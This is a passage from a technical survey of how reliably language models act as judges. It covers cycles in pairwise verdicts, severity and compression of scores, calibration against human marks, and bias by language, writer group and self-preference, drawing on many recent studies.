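Some concentration is automatic, because a single odd verdict can create several cycles. A formula from Kendall and Smith, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models, shows this. If answer i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of cycles among n answers is

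T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples. The second counts the triples that are not cycles, meaning those in which one answer beats both of the others. With eight answers in perfect order, the wins are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and T is 0. If the last answer beats the first and nothing else changes, the wins are 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and T is 6. Reversing the result between two neighbours in the perfect order creates no cycles, because the result is another ranking.

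Automatic clustering does not explain the result for Mistral's worst document, where 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Random verdicts would produce 14 cycles on average, and the maximum is 20, so Mistral's verdicts on that document were no more orderly than random ones. The cause is unclear, but position bias could have contributed, because Gupta and Kumar do not report swapping the order of the summaries.

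### Pairwise choices and pointwise scores

Pointwise scores can't form a cycle, but they can conflict with the same judge's pairwise choices. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts on 23.3% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them. The paper counts it as a conflict when the judge gives two answers equal scores but picks a winner. Those cases need not be contradictions, because two answers of slightly different quality can both deserve a 4.

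To reduce these conflicts, they ask the judge for a score on a finer scale and average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. The method cut the conflicts to 14.9%.

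The study also reports that violations of transitivity fell from 15.2% to 4.4% when verdicts were based on the judge's probabilities from both answer orders. These figures are the percentages of sets of four or five answers with at least one violation, so they are not comparable with cycle rates for triples. Most of the violations were contradictory ties rather than cycles: A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie. A careful judge that can only detect differences of half a point would produce this pattern with answers worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8.

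A judge's pointwise scores and pairwise choices conflict more often when the answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges evaluate six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of different strength, GPT-5-Chat's pairwise choice matched its higher pointwise score on 78% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, the match rate was 42% for GPT-5-Chat and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If neither format allowed ties, unrelated scores and choices would match half the time, so equal scores probably account for many of these mismatches.

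### Consistency tests without labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues designed a test of judges that needs no human labels. One measure is the flip rate, which is how often a verdict changes when the two answers swap order, including changes to or from a tie. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 30 verdicts, from 15 pairs in two orders.

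On the similar answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and needed 4.08 changes per question. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 44% and needed 6.70. The researchers treat the number of changes as a measure of global logic, but most of those changes come from inconsistencies that the swap test already counts. A pair whose two verdicts disagree always needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of Gemini's 4.08 changes and 6.54 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.70. The small remainder doesn't show that cycles were rare. A pair with conflicting verdicts can be settled in favour of either answer with the same number of changes, and that choice often removes a cycle without any further changes.

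According to the study, some of the inconsistency arises because judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, disagreement between orders fell by 16% and the number of changes fell by 11%. This is weak support for the explanation, because changing criteria between pairs should mainly cause cycles, but the larger improvement was in the swap test, which shows the judge the same pair in both orders.

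Tests that don't use labels can still identify a poor judge. If the correct verdicts fit one ranking, and a judge's verdicts need at least four changes to fit any ranking, at least four of those verdicts are wrong. Across the 13 judges, the number of changes needed had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on labelled questions. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation may not hold among judges of similar ability, or for a judge trained to be consistent.

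A judge can be transitive within each run and still rank items differently between runs. A judge that drew a new random order for each run, and answered every comparison according to it, would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues found a less extreme case with three small open models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by need. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings between runs.

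The study also found that the cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of people increased, and contrasted this with a Bradley-Terry simulation in which the rate fell. This comparison is not informative because the researchers sampled the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, so the average cycle rate would stay the same whatever caused the cycles.

### Transitive verdicts that are wrong

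A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive, as long as no two answers have the same length, but it could still be wrong about every pair. In Gupta and Kumar's study, 96% of Mistral's coherence triples were free of cycles, but its ranking of the eight systems had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07 with the human ranking. Mistral put 15 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as people did and 13 in the opposite order.

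Removing cycles does not reliably fix errors, because a cycle shows that at least one verdict is wrong but not which one. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to A. Reversing any one of the three verdicts removes the cycle, but reversing either of the correct ones leaves two verdicts wrong. If the cycle runs the other way, two verdicts are wrong at the start, and reversing one of the three at random leaves an average of 1.67 wrong. Under Bradley-Terry noise the two cycles are equally likely, so reversing a random verdict leaves an average of 1.5 wrong, the same as before the reversal.

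With more answers, a repair can use the other comparisons as evidence of which verdicts to override. Gupta and Kumar tried the repair that overrides the fewest verdicts to produce a single ranking. With Llama as the judge, the repaired ranking matched the human order on one more pair of systems than ranking by win rate did. With GPT-4o-mini it matched on one fewer, and with the other two judges agreement with the human order was unchanged.

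Training on repaired data has had a similar result. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, removed the roughly 20% that conflicted with a cycle-free version of its preferences, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. They measured the share of answers that belong to a group in which preferences form a cycle. This share was 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, far higher than a cycle rate for triples would be, because a group can contain many answers and pairs with conflicting verdicts count as ties that link answers together. For the smaller judge, filtering the training data lowered the share from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

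## Is a judge equally strict with weak and strong answers?

A pairwise verdict shows only which answer a judge prefers. Pointwise scores also show how highly the judge rates each answer, so a judge can rank every answer correctly and still score all of them too low. Severity is the tendency to score below the reference, and leniency is the tendency to score above it.

Correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is. Suppose five essays deserve 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and a judge scores each one 20 points too low. The correlation with the correct scores is still 1, but with a pass mark of 60, only two essays pass when four should.

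A judge may also score weak answers too high and strong answers too low, which is compression. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5:

score = 3 + 0.5(quality − 3).

A judge might give a 2 to an answer worth 1, a 3 to an answer worth 3, and a 4 to an answer worth 5. If weak and strong answers are equally common, the average error is zero and the correlation is again 1, so neither figure shows that the judge is too lenient with weak answers and too strict with strong ones.

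On other material, the same judge would look severe if the average quality were 4, because its scores would be half a point too low on average, and lenient if the average quality were 2, because they would be half a point too high. An auditor therefore has to look at the errors separately in each score band, or range of quality.

### A preregistered test of severity

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores, then had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 essays. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which are scored out of 1,000 points across five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets in the public ASAP dataset. Each judge scored each essay three times at temperature 0.7, without writing out its reasoning, except for one judge that scored only the Portuguese essays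 because its provider withdrew access partway through.

The table shows five of the judges on the Portuguese essays. The human scores came from online essay-correction services.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

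The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were equally severe, although they had the highest and lowest correlations. The correction services may have been too generous, but that would not affect the 219-point gap, because every judge scored the same essays.

Differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance in the scores. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, repeat noise for 7.8%, and differences in severity between topics for the remaining 1.0%. In points, the standard deviation was 64 for severity, 59 for disagreements about particular essays and 43 for repeat noise. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the repeat noise. The percentages depend on the sample, which Sunkavalli drew from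 across the range of human scores.

Each English essay has two independent ratings from trained raters, so the judges can be compared with people. The averages of the two sets of human ratings differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the most extreme of 11 judges with just two sets of human ratings exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among people. The human raters had the advantage of training, while the judges had only a scoring guide in the prompt. If several people supplied each set of ratings, averaging would also have hidden differences between them.

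Sunkavalli then checked whether the order of the judges, from lenient to severe, depended on the wording of the rubric. An independently written Portuguese version gave nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places). In English, tau was 0.56 and 12 pairs changed places, so a team can't assume that a judge known to be lenient will stay lenient under a new prompt. The size of the spread was more stable, and on one English set it was 33% of the score range with the original rubric and 26% with the reworded one.

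Sunkavalli tested whether severity this large affects which judge agrees best with people by estimating each judge's severity on half the essays and subtracting it from the judge's scores on the other half. The judges were ranked before and after by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change in kappa was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that severity has no effect, because the test could have missed a change half as large as the entire range of the judges' kappas on all the essays (0.18 to 0.38).

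Judges are not always this severe. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. Across 240 combinations of model, prompt, scale and task, the average score differed from the human average by a mean of only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also reports fairly small biases on Estonian essays marked out of 27.

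Yes/no verdicts can be severe or lenient too. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the judges 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and asked whether a model's answers matched, their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. But judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, whereas most of some other judges' errors were correct answers that they rejected. A more detailed prompt made nine of the ten models stricter. Because errors were rare, even a judge whose errors were all lenient would raise the pass rate by only a few percentage points.

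### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Averages are enough to compare judges when all of them score the same essays. Human examiners usually mark different scripts, so an examiner's low average may reflect strict marking or weak scripts. Many-facet Rasch measurement can separate the two, provided that the examiners' scripts overlap enough to link them. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write the model as

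log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k.

Here θ is the quality of the answer, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k is the difficulty of getting from score k to the next score. Suppose θ = 1, δ = 0 and the step from 3 to 4 has difficulty 0.5. If a judge with severity 0 gives the answer either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 62%. If the judge's severity is 1, the chance drops to 38%.

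Sunkavalli used a version of this model that sets the severity of the human reference to zero. The judges' severity ranged from −0.38 to 2.34, so for any two neighbouring scores, the odds of getting the higher one were about 15 times greater with the most lenient judge than with the most severe. The model fitted imperfectly because each judge's scores on the five criteria were more strongly correlated than it allows. Sunkavalli therefore also ranked the judges by their average scores, and the order was the same.

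*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch measurement requires the scale to work the same way whichever raters and answers are used. The model gives each judge a single severity for weak and strong answers alike, so a table of these severities can't show compression.

### Regression to the mean

To look for compression, Sunkavalli divided the Portuguese essays into five equal groups by human score. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. A judge that made no mistakes could produce the same pattern, so these large gaps alone don't show compression.

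The reason is regression to the mean. An essay can get a high human score because it is excellent or because the marker was generous. Suppose human scores average 600, and 60% of their variance reflects real differences in quality while the rest comes from marking errors. Essays with a human score of 800 then deserve 600 + 0.6 × 200 = 720 on average. A perfect judge would give them an average of 720 and appear 80 points too severe. Essays with a human score of 400 deserve 480 on average, so the same judge would appear 80 points too lenient with them.

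An auditor can test for real compression by using a second human rater. The auditor groups the essays by the first rater's scores, then compares the judge's average score in each group with the second rater's. In the example, the second rater would also give the top group an average of 720, so a perfect judge would match the second rater in every group. If the two raters' errors are independent, any remaining trend can't come from the first rater's errors. If both raters overrate the same kind of essay, their shared errors will still make the judge look somewhat compressed.

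Sunkavalli ran this test on the four English sets. On two of them, all 11 judges became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays improved. The median change was 0.72 points on one set's 5-point range and 3.28 points on the other's 12-point range. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the median judge became more generous as the essays improved, by 2.04 points on a 25-point range. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each, so the 62 and 216 points are upper limits on the compression there.

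### Compression in other studies

University marking shows a similar pattern. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The table shows the average error on the 608 assignments they kept for testing.

| Human mark (out of 100) | Average machine mark minus human mark |
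|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Each assignment had only one human mark, so regression to the mean accounts for some of this. In earlier studies that the paper cites, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The average mark here was about 64, so an assignment with a 75 would get between 1 and 6 points less from a second marker. Regression could therefore explain up to half of the 12-point shortfall at the top. A general severity of 2 to 3 points explains some of the rest, and compression is the most likely cause of the remainder.

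The standard deviation of the machine marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. These ratios also exaggerate compression, because marking errors widen the spread of the human marks. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.7, even a perfect judge's marks would have a standard deviation 0.84 times theirs.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 often scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low in a medical test where patients draw a clock. Clinicians score each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Of 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, GPT-5 scored 57 as 1. Of 100 drawings with a reference score of 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5.

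Some of this comes from the limits of the scale, since the only possible error on a drawing worth 0 is to score it too high. But an image model that the researchers trained on clock drawings erred towards the middle less often. The paper concludes that GPT-5 can recognise top-quality drawings but tends not to give extreme scores. However, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings worth 4 and to only 22 of those worth 5, which suggests that it didn't distinguish between 4s and 5s as the clinicians did. If it could tell them apart and was merely reluctant to give 5s, it should still have given more 5s to the better drawings.

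Such errors change the screening result only if they move a score across the cutoff. The study counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 does not change the result.

### Ceilings and favourite numbers

Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored answers from 0 to 5 and gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. GPT-5-mini had also written the answers, and many were probably correct, so the high share of 5s is not necessarily a mistake. But the scores can't be used to rank the answers that got a 5.

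A ceiling effect is one distortion that correlation can reveal. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges gave near-perfect scores to most mathematics answers. Their scores hardly varied, so their correlations with human scores were 0.00 and −0.04. Scores can also cluster in the middle. In *MAGIC* (2025), a small open model's scores for practice essays stayed close to the average, while people used the full range.

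Kim and colleagues also tried unusual scales and found that judges give some numbers unusually often, wherever those numbers fall on the scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of evaluations. A 7.0 converts to 80 on a 0–100 scale, so many excellent answers lost 20 points. On average across six benchmarks, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the scores the same answers got on an ordinary 0–100 scale.

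Few teams would choose such a scale, but switching between two common ones, from 0–5 to 0–10, also changed 5% to 20% of converted scores by more than 10 points, depending on the benchmark. Some of these changes are probably random variation between repeated runs.

Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer made large changes less common. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, their share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. On open-ended questions, where the prompt does not define what counts as excellent, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

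### Choosing a scale

The evidence does not favour one scale for every task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six AI judges score 150 items on three scales, allowing fractions on each. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores higher than the other. Agreement between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

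The study recommends the 0–5 scale, but the differences between scales are small and vary by task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and the 0–100 scale did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, though each test had only 25 items. The human raters also agreed least with one another on the 0–10 scale, so its low result may not be entirely due to the AI judges.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were slightly more accurate on finer scales. After converting all scores to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, compared with 0.55 for the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Rounding may explain much of this difference, because the reference scores were averages over 10 or 15 people, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't match an average such as 4.4.

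The scale from −3 to 3 caused a more serious problem, raising toxicity scores by 0.31 points on average. The paper suggests that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of a scale that runs from harmless to very toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the effect. A team can avoid the problem by using a scale whose lowest number means the quality being scored is absent.

### Calibration

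A team can correct a judge's scores by comparing them with human scores on an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers. Sunkavalli tried three corrections:

- **Offset** adds the same number of points to every score, so that the judge's average matches the human average.
- **Linear mapping** multiplies each score by a constant and adds another, so it can also stretch or shrink the scale.
- **Percentile mapping** replaces a score with the human score at the same rank. If 30% of the judge's scores are below 420 and 30% of the human scores are below 560, a 420 becomes a 560.

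The table shows the typical error on Portuguese essays outside the anchor set, averaged over the judges. This error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

| Correction (100 anchor essays) | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Linear mapping | 154 |
| Percentile mapping | 178 |

An offset based on only ten essays reduced the error to 167. Sunkavalli attributes percentile mapping's poor result, an error of 178, to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that the method gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 and a typical correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores. The straight line that minimises squared error would therefore leave an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154, while a line that matches the human spread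 would leave 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176. Percentile mapping also matches that spread, so its error should be close to 176 even without overfitting.

Corsi and colleagues found the same trade-off. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised its weighted kappa from 0.393 to 0.459. Also matching the spread of the human marks raised kappa further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.58. Stretching the marks widens the gap between strong and weak assignments, but it enlarges the judge's errors on individual assignments by the same factor. A team that looked only at kappa would choose the second correction, even though it makes marks less accurate on average.

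An offset can also make some errors worse. Suppose the compressing judge from the start of this section scores a batch with an average quality of 4. Its scores average 3.5, so the offset is half a point. The judge had already overrated an answer worth 2 at 2.5, and adding the offset raises that score to 3.

Changing the prompt was less dependable than correcting the scores. Corsi and colleagues told three models not to bunch their marks in the middle, and none improved. Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, which raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings worth 5 from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on those worth 0. Examples can also lower the average error without helping the judge tell better answers from worse ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), examples moved the judges' essay scores closer to the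 human average and narrowed their spread, but the judges' rankings still had no detectable relationship with the human ones.

### Wrongful fails

With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, according to the human scores. Sunkavalli calibrated Nova Lite's scores with an offset estimated from 100 anchor essays. This cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

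On one of the English sets, Sunkavalli used the second human rater's scores as the reference. Before calibration, the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

Errors remain after calibration because all three corrections keep the essays in the order the judge ranked them, so they can't fix cases where the judge scored the worse of two essays higher. Some of the remaining error also comes from the human scores, so even a perfect judge would not reach zero error. On the English sets, the two human raters' scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77.

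The errors that remain may also differ in kind from people's. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to ratings from 17 small open models, then examined the errors left after accounting for severity and the difficulty of each criterion. For the AI judges, 75% of summaries had above-median leftover errors on factual consistency, compared with 35% on coherence. For people, the figures were 51% and 57%. A single correction to the total score would not remove that difference, so a team that needs accurate scores for factual consistency has to check that criterion separately.

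## Are equally good answers from different groups scored alike?

An AI judge can have a small average error and still be stricter with some writers than with others. Suppose two pupils explain equally well why ice floats, but the judge gives a 4 to the native English speaker and a 3 to the one still learning English. Test developers call a consistent gap like this differential functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as a systematic difference in how often equally able people from different groups answer a question correctly. With AI judges, the groups can be writers of different genders or first languages, or answers in different languages or from different models.

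### Bias and real differences in quality

A gap in average scores between groups does not alone show bias, because one group's answers may be better. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, describes the same problem in surveys. If Indonesians report more happiness than other people on a single question, they may be happier or may tend to pick higher numbers.

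With a separate measure of quality, a regression can distinguish the two:

S = β₀ + β₁q + β₂g + β₃(q × g) + e.

Here S is the judge's score, q is quality measured from a chosen point, g is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other group, and e is noise.

- β₀ is the expected score of a reference-group answer at the chosen point.
- β₁ is how much the score rises with each extra point of quality in the reference group.
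- β₂ is the gap between the groups at the chosen point.
- β₃ is how much that gap changes with each extra point of quality.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 6, q is measured from 3, β₂ is −0.2 and β₃ is −0.1. In the second group, an answer worth 1 loses nothing, one worth 3 loses 0.2 points and one worth 5 loses 0.4. If β₃ were zero, every answer would lose 0.2. With the same data, an auditor who measured q from 1 would get a β₂ of zero, so β₂ means little without β₃.

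A real difference in quality between the groups affects neither β₂ nor β₃. If the second group's answers are 0.6 points worse on average and β₁ is 1, a fair judge will score them 0.6 points lower on average, and both β₂ and β₃ will be zero.

### Matching the answers

The surest way to get two equally good answers is to use the same answer twice and change only a cue about its author, such as a name. Any systematic difference in the scores then comes from the cue. But this method doesn't test for the effect of real differences in how groups write, so a judge whose scores don't change with the name could still give lower scores to a language learner's phrasing.

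Translating an answer or rewriting it in another dialect changes the text itself, so the two versions may no longer be equally good, for instance if the translator picks a vaguer technical term. Whether they should get the same score also depends on the rubric. Writing "ice don't sink" should not lower a mark for science but may lower one for standard written English.

Researchers can also take real answers that human markers scored the same and compare the judge's scores across groups. This tests the judge on real writing, but any bias in the human scores distorts the comparison. If the markers unfairly take half a point off learners' essays and the judge does the same, the comparison shows no gap. If only the markers do so, a fair judge looks lenient towards learners.

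Random errors in the human scores can also make a fair judge look biased, because of the regression to the mean described earlier. Suppose learners' essays deserve 1 point less on average than native speakers' essays, and 70% of the variance in human scores within each group reflects quality. When a learner and a native speaker both get a 4 from the markers, the learner's score is more likely to be higher than the essay deserves. A judge that makes no mistakes will score the learner's essay 0.3 points lower on average, so β₂ will be −0.3.

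### Answers in different languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used professional translations of 11,478 multiple-choice questions, in English and 14 other languages. Seven AI judges, including GPT-5.1, had to choose between the correct option and a wrong one.

When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges did little better than guessing. The gap was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, business and economics.

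This test cannot detect a constant penalty on Swahili, because both options would receive it. Low accuracy means the judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to a negative β₃. The gap may also partly reflect flaws in the translations or differences in the judges' knowledge in each language, since they had to know the answers.

Zhou and colleagues also paired an English option with one in another language and told the judges to ignore language. They measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the English option was correct minus its accuracy when the other option was correct. For example, a judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% picks English 60% of the time, although English is correct only half the time. A judge that couldn't read Swahili would not show this preference if it could still tell correct English options from wrong ones.

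Judges mostly favoured the English option when the question was in English, but results varied when the question was in the other language. In that case, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English in almost every language pair, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the other language.

Predictability may explain part of the difference between languages, since judges' preferences had a modest correlation, of about 0.3 to 0.4, with how predictable they found the text. But language still affected M-Prometheus's choices after the researchers accounted for predictability, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

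Scoring each answer on its own can reveal a constant penalty against a group's answers. Zhou and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 in which judges tended to give lower scores to answers in languages with little training data.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took good answers in four languages and damaged them, for example by deleting sentences or changing numbers. The judge, a compressed version of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, chose between the original and the damaged version. When ties are left out, it picked the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, only 48% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

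In KC's paper, a combined reliability score that penalises bias is 0.550 in Swahili and 0.714 in Hindi. This gap of 16.4 points is slightly smaller than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy. KC reports it as 23 points, which appears to be the difference as a percentage of the Hindi score, and uses that figure to argue that accuracy understates the problem.

The comparison between languages is also weak. Each language had only ten original answers, and these were not translations of the answers in the other languages. One type of damage removes capitalised or name-like words, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so the same edit may do more harm in some languages than in others.

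### Essays by different groups of pupils

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues had GPT-4o score 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They averaged its scores across five wordings of the prompt and compared the averages with trained human raters' scores on the same 1-to-6 scale.

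Gender made almost no difference. Where the study detected an effect at all, gender explained less than 1% of the variation in scoring errors.

First language mattered more. In a separate session, GPT-4o guessed from each essay whether its writer was a native speaker. Among the essays it classified correctly, first language explained about 9% of the variation in scoring errors after allowing for the human score, and the average size of the error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers. Among the remaining essays, the overall effect was too small to detect.

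The essays whose writers were recognised as non-native probably contained more learner errors, which may have made them harder to score, so this does not show that the recognition itself made the scoring worse.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was too strict or too lenient with these writers. The study's regression has a positive coefficient for correctly identified non-native writers, which the paper interprets as larger errors. But the errors in the regression can be negative, so a positive coefficient means that scores shifted in one direction, and the paper does not say whether they went up or down. The evidence is also limited, since 374 of the 561 essays by non-native writers were on one topic and the other five topics had only 26 to 60 each.

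Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference by gender or first language. They also cite 2021 work on three older automated scorers whose biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status differed between scorers, so a result for one judge may not apply to another. Yang and colleagues found little gender bias, but they did not test for bias by dialect or by race, although their dataset records race. Most of the research concerns essays, and *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) notes that little is known about science answers, which are usually much shorter.

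### Do judges favour their own answers?

An auditor can also group answers by the model that wrote them. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Most researchers now call it self-preference. It is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer 90% of the time may have written the better answer that often.

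One solution is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

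These figures are not fully comparable between models, because a top-ranked answer can't move up much. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its bias could not exceed about 1 place. Its bias was 0.97, close to that limit, although Ansari and colleagues describe it as only the fourth-largest effect.

Comparing judges' scores instead of their rankings would confuse self-preference with strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with other models' answers and ranked its own above 94% of competing answers.

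The ranks do not show whose judgment was better. If a model writes thorough answers and values thoroughness as a judge, it will rank its own answers highly, and doctors might agree with it. The doctors' review was not finished when the paper was published.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, explain how a common measure of bias goes wrong. They had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers from all four families, with no model judging its own answers. The average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is

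P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is any extra support from judge j. The b values sum to zero, as do the γ values for each judge and for each family of answers.

The obvious measure of a judge's bias towards its own family subtracts its average support for the other three families from its support for its own. Because the terms sum to zero, this gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff) for family f, which mixes the family's strength (b_f) with the bias (γ_ff). By this measure, Qwen judges favoured their own family by 16.0 percentage points, and Yi judges were slightly biased against theirs. Comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers removes the strength term and gives (4/3)γ_ff. By this second measure, Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the bias for all four families was between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

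Familiarity may explain some of this. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though that does not prove familiarity caused the effect.

Judges can also choose their own wrong answers because they can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that the judge had answered wrongly, or less well than another model. They measured how often the judge preferred its own answer to the better one, then repeated the test with an equally unsuccessful answer from a third model in place of the judge's. On one set of exam questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers a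 43% chance, so only the 19-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

Across all the tests, which mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also occurred with other models' answers. Judges differed widely, however. Some were clearly biased towards their own answers, but this was offset in the average by others that favoured other models' wrong answers over their own.

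### The effect of a label

The studies above concern the text of the answers, but a judge's scores may also change when it is told that an answer is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent models. To remove differences in writing style, the study had each model choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The judges then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

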